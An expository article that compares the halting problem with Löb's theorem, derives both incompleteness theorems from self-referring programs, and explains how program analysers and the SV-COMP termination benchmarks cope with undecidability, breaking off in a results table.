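# Why getting round the halting problem does not get round Löb's theorem

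## The halting problem, Löb's theorem and the question about them

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every computer program and every input, whether the program ever stops when run on that input. No program can do this. Löb's theorem, which the German mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955, is about formal proof in theories of arithmetic. Löb showed that if such a theory proves the statement "if this theory proves φ, then φ", where φ is some sentence about numbers, then it already proves φ itself. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that statement for every φ.

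The halting problem and Löb's theorem both come from self-reference. Programmers work around the halting problem with tools that check other programs for endless loops and similar faults. These tools are useful even though none can handle every program. In 2013, Jacob Steinhardt, Benja Fallenstein and others argued about whether Löb's theorem stops mattering in practice for the same reason. The answer depends on details that popular versions of the two theorems tend to leave out, so the exact statements and proofs come first.

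### Why no program decides halting

Suppose there were a program H that takes any program p and any input x and correctly answers whether p halts on x. A program is a piece of text, so a program can take another program, or its own text, as input. A programmer could then write a program q that takes a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts on the input p. If p does halt, q goes into an endless loop, and otherwise q stops at once.

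When q is run on q, it loops forever if H outputs that q halts on q, and it stops if H outputs that it does not. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that this argument works for essentially any notion of computation, from Turing machines (the idealised computers Alan Turing described in 1936) to flowcharts. For any proposed H, the argument produces a specific program on which H fails.

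Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not appear in it. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a real number, and he proved that no machine can decide whether another will go on printing digits forever. That problem is strictly harder than the halting problem. He also proved that no machine can decide whether another will ever print a given symbol. This second problem is equivalent to the halting problem. The familiar self-referential argument appears in a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since most of the necessary ideas are his.

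Some working programmers did not accept that the halting problem is unsolvable. Christopher Strachey presented the result to readers of *The Computer Journal* in 1965, for programs in a language that preceded C, and several of them disagreed with him in the same volume, as the blogger egdaylight recounts.

It is easier to confirm that a program halts than that it never will. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this. But a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow, and watching for a repeating cycle does not help in general, because a program can run forever without repeating itself. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a search for larger and larger twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. If such pairs ran out, the search would continue forever through ever larger numbers without finding another pair.

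Logicians call a set decidable when a mechanical method can tell its members from its non-members, and semi-decidable when a mechanical method can list its members. The set of halting pairs of program and input is semi-decidable, because a method can run every program on every input, a few steps at a time in turn, and list each pair that halts. The set of pairs that never halt is not even semi-decidable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a set is decidable if both it and its complement are semi-decidable. To decide whether an item is in the set, one can generate both lists together until the item appears on one of them. A method for listing all the non-halting pairs would therefore solve the halting problem.

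### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

Many other properties of programs are undecidable too. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, considered programs that list numbers. He showed that no general method can decide from the program whether the listed set has a given property, unless all such sets have the property or none does. For example, no method can tell in every case whether the list contains the number 7, whether it is finite, or whether it is empty. Computer scientists now state the theorem for the behaviour of programs generally, saying that a property is undecidable if it depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others lack it.

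This follows from the halting problem, though Rice's own proof is different. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program lists the number 7. For any program p and input x, we can write a new program that runs p on x, ignores the result, and then prints 7. The new program lists 7 exactly when p halts on x, so the checker would also decide halting, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other property of this kind, sometimes after replacing the property with its opposite.

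Rice showed in the same paper that non-trivial properties of the sets that programs list are still undecidable when we admit only programs that return a value on every input, so that halting never comes up.

The theorem still allows methods that work in individual cases. "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions", Rice wrote. For any one program and input, either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" correctly answers whether it halts, though nobody may know which. More usefully, whole families of programs are easy to check. A program with no loops and no recursion halts, and so does a loop that only counts down from a fixed number to zero. A checker can be right about all of these and many harder programs without contradicting anything that Turing, Kleene or Rice proved.

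So nobody can write one checker that determines, for every program, whether it halts. People often misread this as meaning that nobody can settle the question for any interesting program. A 2011 column in Communications of the ACM describes how unsolvability looked like "an insurmountable wall" to its author as a graduate student. The column calls it remarkable that Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko had just published an article arguing that termination can often be proved after all.

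### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

Löb's theorem requires a theory that can express claims about proofs. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms fix how the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication behave on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA also has an induction axiom for each formula: if the formula holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can tell whether a given sentence is one of them. A machine can also check every step of a proof, so whether a given text is a correct PA proof of a given sentence is decidable.

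PA's formulas are only about numbers. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how they can also express statements about proofs. He gave every formula and every sequence of formulas its own number, so that a machine can convert text to numbers and back. "The number x codes a proof of the formula with code y" is then a relation between numbers, and a formula of PA can express it. PA proves each true instance of this formula and refutes each false one, because each instance can be checked by a finite calculation.

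□φ is the sentence "there is a number that codes a PA proof of φ". A search through 0, 1, 2 and so on will find such a number if one exists, and will otherwise never end. Like the halting problem, provability in PA is semi-decidable but not decidable.

□φ is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when PA proves φ, and PA may or may not prove □φ. It is easy to confuse this sentence with our own statement, made from outside PA, that PA proves φ.

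Let ⊥ be a plainly false sentence, such as 0 = 1. A theory is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and for PA the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses this. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, since ⊥ is not true. The language of arithmetic cannot define "true" for all its own sentences, so no single sentence in it expresses "everything PA proves is true". The nearest substitute is the reflection principle, a family of statements □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ.

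If PA is sound, every one of these statements is true. The chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, from the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, describes Löb's theorem as overturning the natural expectation that PA would prove them.

The proof of the theorem uses three facts about □ that logicians call the derivability conditions. They hold for any sentences φ and ψ.

- **D1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
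- **D2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof of φ has some code number n, and PA can verify by a finite check that n codes a proof of φ. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line, and PA can prove that this construction works. D3 is the condition that PA can itself verify D1, and establishing it requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that this would take about a dozen tedious pages and omits them. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a clumsier set of conditions in 1939, which Löb later simplified to these three.

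D1 is a rule about theorems. It does not give the implication φ → □φ, which is false when φ is true but has no proof in PA. A well-known fallacy depends on missing this distinction.

The conditions also rule out some substitutes for □. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a modified notion of provability, in which φ is provable if some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. For a consistent theory, the same sentences are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary one. Yet the theory can prove its own "consistency" when Rosser's notion replaces □, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on Gödel.

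### The proof of Löb's theorem

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel had shown how to build a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability. His method generalizes to the diagonal lemma, which says that for any property a formula of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if the code of D has the property". Henkin asked whether a sentence H is provable if PA proves it equivalent to its own provability (H ↔ □H). The answer isn't obvious, because H is true if it has a proof and false if it has none, and neither case seems to lead to a contradiction.

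Löb's theorem covers H and much else:

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Since PA proves □H → H, it proves H.

For the proof, suppose PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ, or in words, "if this sentence is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of the following lines, in the order used in *The Unprovability of Consistency*.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
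2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by D2 again.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 can be derived for any φ. The proof first uses the reflection statement at line 8 and ends at line 12.

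Löb's proof has the same structure as Curry's paradox, which "proves" that Santa Claus exists from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. This derivation proves the sentence itself, so Santa Claus exists without the assumption. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), stresses both how close the two arguments are and where they differ. On the usual view, the paradox shows that some instances of the principle about truth are false. The reflection statements □φ → φ, however, are all true if the axioms are sound, but PA cannot prove them all.

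The proof of Löb's theorem does not assume that PA settles every sentence, or that a search for a proof always ends. This matters for the question about program-checking tools, because the contradiction in the halting problem requires an H that always returns an answer, while Löb's argument works even for a theory that leaves many questions open, as PA does.

Löb's theorem allows PA to prove some reflection statements. If PA proves φ, it trivially proves □φ → φ, because any statement implies a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states the result that PA proves the reflection statement for φ only in the trivial case where it also proves φ.

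### Consistency as a special case

When φ is ⊥, the assumption is that PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, which is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, the sentence that expresses PA's consistency. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves ⊥. So if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel stated it in 1931 and outlined a different proof. It holds for any consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic for the derivability conditions, including the standard set theory ZFC, in which mathematicians can formalise most of their subject.

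Gödel's theorem also shows that a consistent theory can be unsound. Suppose we add □⊥ to PA as an axiom, where □ still refers to proofs in PA. If PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, so the enlarged theory is consistent too, but its new axiom is false. The enlarged theory also proves its own inconsistency, because any proof in PA is also a proof in the enlarged theory.

### Reading Löb's theorem correctly

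By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove "if S has a proof in this theory, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can prove anyway, so the statement adds nothing. It is like a shop guarantee that covers only goods the shop has already tested.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem*, sums up the theorem by saying that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". That is fair if "assert" means "prove, or take as an axiom, for every sentence, with □ referring to that same system". The guide then gives a puzzle showing how easy the theorem is to misapply. In ordinary logic, the deduction theorem states that if adding a hypothesis X lets you prove Y, then X → Y is provable on its own. Löb's theorem leads from □φ → φ to φ, so it seems that (□φ → φ) → φ must be provable for every φ. By propositional logic, this implies ¬□φ → φ, so every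 sentence without a proof is true. Since there is no proof that 2 = 1, it would follow that 2 = 1.

The mistake is at line 11 of the proof. D1 turns a theorem of PA into a theorem about provability in PA. If □φ → φ is only an added hypothesis, line 10 shows that ψ follows from PA together with that hypothesis. Line 11 needs a proof of ψ in PA alone, which D1 does not supply. PA does prove □(□φ → φ) → □φ, but the faulty version drops the box around the hypothesis.

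Löb's theorem applies to sound theories as well as unsound ones, so PA's inability to prove that its own proofs are reliable is not evidence that PA is unsound. A proof of PA's consistency inside PA would not reassure a doubter anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency.

Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of PA's consistency inside PA, but not a proof by other means. For many theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gödel's theorems, consistency can be proved by an argument that mathematicians generally accept. But the argument has to use some assumption that the theory lacks, so it won't reassure someone who also doubts that assumption. This is why the theorem was such a blow to Hilbert, who had hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories like ZFC using much weaker ones.

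Someone who accepts PA as sound can add its consistency statement, ¬□⊥, as an axiom. The resulting theory is stronger than PA, and sound if PA is. It cannot prove its own consistency statement either, and the same person has equal reason to add that as an axiom. *The Unprovability of Consistency* follows the corresponding series for ZFC, in which each theory proves that the earlier ones are consistent. The series runs through infinitely many theories and then to their union, which also cannot prove its own consistency.

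## How one self-referring program yields both theorems

Gödel proved his incompleteness theorems in 1931, before anyone had a general definition of a computer program. Using programs makes the proofs much shorter, and a small change to the program q from the halting proof leads to Löb's theorem.

### Incompleteness from the halting problem

In its simplest form, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any sound theory with mechanically recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove. This follows from the halting problem alone.

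PA can express "program p halts on input x", because a number can code a finished run of a program just as it can code a proof. Suppose a sound theory T settled every statement of this kind. We could then find out whether p halts on x by checking all possible texts, shortest first, until we found a T-proof of "p halts on x" or of "p does not halt on x". We would eventually find one, because T settles the question, and its conclusion would be true, because T is sound. This would solve the halting problem, so there is no such T. Aaronson writes in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* that he likes to teach the theorem this way because students can skip the coding of formulas as numbers.

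Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, gets a similar result from a weaker assumption. We run p on x instead of searching for a proof that it halts, and at the same time we search for a T-proof that p never halts on x. If p halts, we answer "yes", which is correct. If we find the proof, we answer "no", which is correct as long as T is consistent. If p did halt on x despite this proof, T could also prove that it halts, by writing out the finished run, so T would prove a contradiction.

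This method never gives a wrong answer, so it must sometimes give no answer. In such a case, p runs forever and T has no proof that it does. Every consistent theory of this kind therefore fails to prove some true statement that a program never halts, although it proves every true statement that a program halts.

T might still prove the false statement that p halts, because a consistent theory can be unsound. Gödel ruled this out with an extra assumption called ω-consistency, under which a theory can't prove that some number has a property while refuting it for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936, and Aaronson gives a version of Rosser's theorem in terms of programs, with a guessing problem in place of the halting problem. The guesser receives a program M that may answer yes, answer no or run forever. The guesser must always stop. If M answers, the guesser must give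 the same answer, and if M runs forever, the guesser may give either answer.

No program can always stop and correctly guess the yes-or-no answer of every program that gives one. If such a guesser existed, we could write a program Q that takes any program M, asks the guesser what M answers when run on its own text, and returns the opposite. Q always stops, so Q run on its own text gives an answer. The guesser has to match that answer, but Q returns the opposite of the guess. A consistent theory that settled every sentence would give us a guesser, because we could search for a proof or disproof of "M answers yes" and guess yes if we found a proof and no if we found a disproof. So no such theory exists. A reader pointed out to Aaronson that Kleene's 1967 textbook has essentially the same argument.

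### From the program Z to Löb's theorem

In *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, Oberhoff (2019) remarks that the second incompleteness theorem does not follow naturally from the parallel search, which shows that an unprovable statement exists without identifying it. Avigad and Oberhoff both go on to write a specific program, and in 2023 Jessica Taylor used this program to prove Löb's theorem.

Let L be a theory at least as strong as PA. The program Z takes a program A as input and goes through all possible texts in order. If it finds an L-proof of "A never halts when run on A", it stops. Otherwise it runs forever. Z is the same as the program q from the halting proof, except that it searches for proofs instead of using the imagined halting checker H.

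Now run Z on its own text, and let G be the sentence "Z never halts when run on Z".

1. Suppose that Z halts on Z. It stops only if it finds an L-proof of G, so L proves G.
2. L also proves that Z halts on Z, because the finished run can be written out in L and checked step by step. So L proves ¬G.
3. L is then inconsistent. Therefore, if L is consistent, Z never halts on Z, and G is true.
4. Suppose that L proves its own consistency. L is strong enough to carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "if L is consistent, then G". Hence L proves G.
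5. Z goes through every text, so it finds this proof of G and stops. By step 2, L proves ¬G as well, and L is inconsistent.

This is the second incompleteness theorem. Z halts on Z exactly when L proves G, so G is Gödel's "I am not provable" written as a statement about a program.

To get Löb's theorem, suppose PA proves □P → P for some sentence P, and let L be PA with ¬P added as an axiom. From ¬P and □P → P, L proves ¬□P, which means that PA does not prove P. PA does not prove P exactly when L is consistent, because if PA proved P, L would prove both P and ¬P, and if L proved a contradiction, PA could prove P by assuming ¬P and deriving that contradiction. PA proves this equivalence, so L proves its own consistency. By the five steps, L is inconsistent, and so PA proves P.

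Taylor's proof treats Löb's theorem as the second incompleteness theorem for a different theory. Salehi (2015), in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, points out that textbooks usually prove Löb's theorem by taking a standard proof of the second incompleteness theorem and replacing every ⊥ with φ.

Taylor credited Oberhoff with essentially the same proof of the second incompleteness theorem and also referred readers to Aaronson's proof of the first. Oberhoff had started by trying to repair a flawed argument in Aaronson's book *Quantum Computing since Democritus*. Aaronson (2018) introduced Oberhoff's essay on his blog, in *Incompleteness ex machina*, and said that experts would find nothing new in it. Avigad's 2005 notes already contain the program.

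### What the theory has to prove about itself

Steps 1 to 3 are an argument about L that we make from outside. Step 4 requires the same argument to be made within L, and nothing in the halting problem corresponds to this. At this point, Oberhoff says that the reader needs some faith.

The difficulty is in step 2. If a program halts, L can prove that it halts, because the finished run can be written out. In step 4, L has to prove the general statement "if Z halts on Z, then L proves that Z halts on Z". There is no finished run to work from here, so L has to prove that any such run, whatever its length, could be turned into a proof.

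A sentence is Σ₁ if it has the form "some number passes this mechanical check", so a search for such a number halts if the sentence is true. "Z halts on Z" is a Σ₁ sentence, and so is □φ. L needs to be able to prove σ → □σ for Σ₁ sentences σ, where □ now refers to proofs in L. The derivability condition D3, □φ → □□φ, is the special case in which σ is □φ. Salehi observes that all existing proofs of D3 prove the general statement, and that few books print a proof. He adds that some proofs of the second incompleteness theorem avoid D3, so a theory doesn't have to meet the requirement in this exact form.

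Avigad uses another program, s, to show the difference between arguing from outside T and from inside it. The program is built from a list of all the programs that T proves halt on every input. On input x, s runs the xth program on the list on x and adds one to the result. If every program on the list does halt on every input, so does s. But T cannot prove that s does, because s would then be on the list, and on the input equal to its own position it would have to return one more than it returns. Our proof that s always halts relies on the assumption that every listed program does. If T is strong enough to formalize that proof, it therefore cannot prove the assumption.

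Logicians who have checked these theorems by computer have found the same gap. O'Connor proved the first incompleteness theorem in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. In *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, he explains that the second theorem would have followed if he had written the proof inside PA, but does not follow from a proof in Coq. Paulson proved the second theorem in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), using a theory of finite sets, where coding is easier than in arithmetic. He warns that D3 looks like D1 but does not follow from it.

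Kirst and a colleague had earlier derived the first incompleteness theorem from undecidability, by the kind of argument given above. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster write that this approach does not in general extend to the second theorem or to Löb's, because those theorems depend on the details of how a theory describes its own proofs. The first theorem needs only a formula that T proves of a sentence exactly when T proves the sentence itself. Löb's theorem fails for some formulas that meet this condition, much as it does for Rosser's modified notion of provability. For Löb's theorem, the formula must also satisfy D2 and D3. The paper builds a formula in Rocq (the new name of Coq) and checks D1 and D2 for it, but leaves D3 for future work.

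Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, report what they believe are the first complete computer-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems within arithmetic, along with Löb's theorem. For the first theorem they needed only R₀, a very weak theory without induction. Apart from the rules for equality, its axioms give the sums and products of particular numbers, state which numbers are different, and list the numbers below each number. The first theorem holds for any theory that extends R₀, has mechanically recognisable axioms and proves no false Σ₁ sentence. For the second theorem and Löb's theorem, they started from a stronger theory with induction for Σ₁ formulas. The second theorem also holds for some weaker theories, but their proof uses this induction to reason about formulas and proofs in general.

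### Consistency as a claim about one program

A program C goes through all texts in order and halts if it finds a PA-proof of 0 = 1. PA is consistent exactly when C never halts, so the sentence ¬□⊥ amounts to a statement that C runs forever.

The halting problem already implied that PA fails to prove some true statement of this kind. The second incompleteness theorem identifies one that anyone who relies on PA has reason to care about. The unsound theory from the previous section, PA with □⊥ as an extra axiom, amounts to PA with the false axiom that C halts. It is consistent because no finite part of C's run shows that C will go on forever.

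If PA is consistent, C never halts, but PA cannot prove this. A program that just prints "never halts" would then be right about C, so undecidability alone does not make C hard for a halting checker.

The reflection statement □φ → φ likewise says that φ is true if a search for a PA-proof of φ halts.

The connection also runs from halting to provability. If T proves no false Σ₁ sentence, a program p halts on x exactly when T proves "p halts on x". A result named after Harvey Friedman, Warren Goldfarb and Leo Harrington, which Saitou and Noguchi also checked by computer, shows that T need only be consistent if we choose a different sentence for it to prove. For every Σ₁ sentence σ there is a sentence π such that, if T is consistent, T proves π exactly when σ is true. Questions about whether programs halt are thus equivalent to questions about whether sentences have proofs. A hypothetical device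 that answered every halting question would also answer every provability question, including whether PA is consistent.

### Where the two results differ

Although the proofs are so similar, the theorems rule out different things.

| | Halting problem | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What it is about | Any program H offered as a halting checker | Any theory T that satisfies the derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma |
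| Where failure occurs | At least one pair of program and input for each H | Every sentence φ that T does not prove |
| What is impossible | H answers correctly in every case | T proves □φ → φ for such a φ |
| Role of unanswered questions | The contradiction needs an H that always answers | The proof works even if T leaves many sentences open |
| What would count as an escape | Correct answers for the programs someone cares about, with no answer for some others | Acceptance of □φ → φ for one's own proof system before φ has a proof, without inconsistency |

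The second row matters most for the dispute of 2013. A halting checker that fails on Z and its relatives may still handle every program a company wants to ship. Löb's theorem leaves no comparable set of easy cases. For example, if PA does not prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, then it does not prove "if PA proves that there are infinitely many twin primes, then there are infinitely many" either. The twin prime conjecture does not involve self-reference, and replacing it with a simpler sentence would help only if PA could prove the simpler sentence outright.

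A halting checker can avoid mistakes by answering "unsure", but PA already leaves many sentences undecided and Löb's theorem still applies to it. Someone trying to escape Löb's theorem also wants the system to accept that its own verdicts are correct.

### Accurate systems that people trust

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (FORC 2026), Panigrahy and Sharan apply both Gödel's and Turing's arguments to AI systems that either answer a problem or say "don't know". Such a system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. A group of people *trusts* it if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate, for whatever reason. It is a *human-level reasoning system* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three for checking programs, for planning and for finding paths through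 graphs.

The shortest version of the proof is about whether a program halts on a given input. For any deterministic AI system A, we can write a program that takes a program P and uses A to determine whether P halts on P. If A answers "does not halt", the program stops, and otherwise it loops forever. This program is Z with the AI system in place of the proof search. Suppose the program is run on its own text. If A is accurate, it cannot answer "does not halt", because the program would then stop and the answer would be wrong. So the program never stops, and A cannot give that answer. But people who assume that A is accurate can conclude from this reasoning that the program never stops.

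Panigrahy and Sharan use a more elaborate program for the question of whether a program halts on every input. Its input is a program P and a record of A's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, the new program runs P on that same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, the new program always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P always halts. But A cannot give that verdict about the new program. If it did, we could give the new program its own text and the record of A's run on it, and its output would have to differ from itself.

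The undecidability of halting is not enough to prove the theorem, because a system that always answers "don't know" is perfectly accurate. In another result, Panigrahy and Sharan construct, for any time limit of T steps, a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps. An accurate system that runs for slightly less than T steps has to answer "don't know" about this program, even though anyone can decide the question by running the program for T steps. The proofs rely on Turing's self-referring program rather than on undecidability. As in Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, someone outside the system then assumes that the system is sound and reaches a conclusion that the system cannot.

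So the theorem depends only on steps 1 to 3 of the argument about Z and does not use Löb's theorem. The people reasoning about A assume that it is accurate, but A does not have to assume this itself. If A did accept its own accuracy as a premise and reasoned from it as they do, it would answer "does not halt", the program would halt, and A would no longer be accurate. This corresponds to steps 4 and 5.

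Panigrahy and Sharan also weaken accuracy to calibration. When a calibrated system gives a probability that a program halts, the true probability must be within 0.25 of it. For any calibrated system that always stops, they construct a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 but for which the system always outputs "don't know".

"Human-level" is a very demanding standard here, since a system that misses a single problem fails to meet it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The humans' advantage also depends entirely on their trust in A, and if that trust is misplaced, their proof may have a false conclusion. This separates the result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's well-known argument that humans can see truths no machine can prove. A standard objection to that argument is that humans can't be certain their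 own reasoning is sound, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim otherwise. Engineers could build an improved system that gives the right answer about A's troublesome program, but the new system would have a troublesome program of its own, just as each theory in the series built by adding consistency axioms cannot prove its own consistency.

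## How program analysers cope with undecidability

A program analyser takes a program and a specification of what the program should or should not do, and returns "satisfies", "violates" or "unsure". It is sound if every "satisfies" or "violates" it returns is correct. The halting proof no longer produces a contradiction when the analyser can return "unsure", because that answer never counts as a mistake.

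### Adding "unsure" to the halting proof

The program q in the halting proof uses a supposed halting checker to predict whether q itself will halt, and then does the opposite. Suppose we replace the checker with a sound analyser A that always stops. As before, q loops forever if A outputs "halts", and stops if A outputs "does not halt". A can also output "unsure", and in that case we let q stop.

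When q runs on its own text, A cannot answer "halts", because q would then loop, or "does not halt", because q would then stop. So A answers "unsure" and q stops. A has not identified q as a program that halts, but a sound analyser is allowed to answer "unsure".

We now know that q halts on q, so we could add this case to A by hand, but there would be another program that the improved analyser couldn't decide. A programmer can improve any sound analyser in this way, so there is no best one. An analyser that always answers "unsure" is also sound, so soundness is only useful if the analyser also gives a good share of definite answers.

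The analyser also has to stop. The simplest way to ensure this is to set a time limit and have the analyser return "unsure" when time runs out.

### Intervals that cover every possible value

Take this small program, in which s is an input:

```
s := any whole number from 1 to 3
i := 0
while i < 10:
    i := i + s
```

Abstract interpretation replaces the exact values in a program with a coarser description that includes every value that could occur. Interval analysis describes each variable by a lowest and a highest value. The analyser works through the program with these ranges, so it handles all the inputs at once.

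Here s ranges from 1 to 3, and i is 0 when the program first reaches the loop. One pass adds between 1 and 3. The range for i at the top of the loop has to cover both the first arrival and the return after a pass, so it grows to 0 to 3. Repeating this gives:

| Round | i at the top of the loop | i after one more pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 6 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 1 to 9 |
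| 4 | 0 to 9 | 1 to 12 |
| 5 | 0 to 12 | 1 to 12 |

In round 5, only values up to 9 enter the loop again, so a further pass gives nothing above 12. Another round would change nothing, so the analyser stops. The range 0 to 12 holds for every input and every number of passes. Since the program leaves the loop only when i is at least 10, the final value lies between 10 and 12.

If the specification is "i never exceeds 12", the analyser can return "satisfies". If it is "i is never 11", the analyser has to return "unsure", because 11 is in the range, even though i never equals 11: it ends at 10 when s is 1 or 2 and at 12 when s is 3. Computer scientists call such a description an over-approximation, because it includes every value that occurs and may include some that never do.

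With a limit of a million instead of 10, the same calculation would take over 300,000 rounds, and with no limit it would never settle. Analysers therefore use a shortcut called widening. When an upper bound keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with infinity. In our example this gives a range from 0 upwards, and one more round using the condition i < 10 narrows it back to 0 to 12. In other loops the lost precision is harder to recover. Widening ensures that the analyser itself halts, but it leads to more "unsure" answers.

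### Ranking functions

To prove that a loop ends, an analyser can look for a ranking function, a whole-number quantity that is never negative when a pass begins and falls by at least 1 with each pass. No such quantity can keep falling forever, so the loop must end.

For our program, 10 − i works. When a pass begins, i is between 0 and 9, so 10 − i is between 1 and 10. Each pass lowers it by s, which is at least 1 according to the interval analysis. The loop therefore makes at most 10 passes. If s is 3, the quantity goes from 10 to 7, 4, 1 and then −2, at which point the loop ends.

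Now replace the first line of the program with these three:

```
x := any whole number from 0 to 3
y := x + 1
s := y - x
```

The new s is always 1, so the loop still ends after 10 passes. But the interval analysis gives 0 to 3 for x and 1 to 4 for y, and these ranges don't record that y is always one more than x. They therefore put s anywhere from 1 − 3 = −2 to 4 − 0 = 4. This range includes 0, and the loop would run forever if s were 0. The analyser must answer "unsure" rather than "halts" or "does not halt", because it cannot tell from the range whether s is ever 0.

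An analyser that also tracked the differences between variables would find that s is 1 and settle the question. It would need more computation for every program and would still fail on some other programs.

Some programs are hard to analyse because they encode unsolved mathematical problems. The Collatz process starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, stopping when it reaches 1. Starting from 7, the values climb to 52 before reaching 1 after 16 steps. The Collatz conjecture is that this process stops for every starting number. On an RWTH Aachen University mailing list, a contributor named Florian answered a question about termination benchmarks by pointing out that one of the benchmark programs encodes this conjecture. Proving or disproving that the program always halts would settle the conjecture. Florian added that,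 in general, nobody knows the right answers for these benchmarks.

Working tools combine several methods. Moussaoui Remil and Urban (2026) describe ReFuncTion, an analyser that uses abstract interpretation to find ranking functions, with different formulas for different ranges of the variables. It also infers conditions that guarantee a program will halt. If s can be any whole number in our original loop, one such condition would be that s is at least 1. RWTH Aachen University's *AProVE (KoAT + LoAT)* (2025) translates a C program into a simpler system of updates to whole numbers. One component, KoAT, then searches for a proof that the system halts, and another, LoAT, for a proof that it does not.

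### Checking every short run

Bounded model checking keeps the exact values but examines only runs up to a fixed length. The tool copies a loop's body a fixed number of times and translates the result into a logical formula, which has a solution exactly when some input leads to a violation within that many passes. A solver then searches for a solution. Whether one exists is decidable, because program variables in a real computer have finitely many possible values.

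The table compares the two methods on our original program, with bounds of 3 and 10 passes for bounded model checking.

| Specification | True? | Interval analysis | Up to 3 passes | Up to 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i never exceeds 12 | Yes | Satisfies | Unsure | Satisfies |
| i is never 11 | Yes | Unsure | Unsure | Satisfies |
| i is never 12 | No | Unsure | Unsure | Violates |

When the tool finds a violation, it can also give the input that causes it, here s = 3, and anyone can confirm this by running the program. Finding no violation is weaker evidence. After 3 passes, no run of our program has finished, so later passes could still break the specification. With a bound of 10, the tool can also check that no run needs an eleventh pass, and this check justifies the answer "satisfies". For a loop with no fixed maximum number of passes, bounded model checking alone can find violations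 but cannot rule them out.

### How often the tools give up

The International Competition on Software Verification, or SV-COMP, tests analysers every year on a large public collection of programs. In its termination category, a program satisfies the specification if it halts on every input and violates it if it can run forever. The 2026 competition had 2,146 such tasks. According to SV-COMP (2026), 1,346 of the programs always halt and 800 do not.

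The tools had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each task. The best three did as follows, according to Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*:

| Tool | Solved | Right but unconfirmed | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 162 (8%) | 1 | 203 (9%) |
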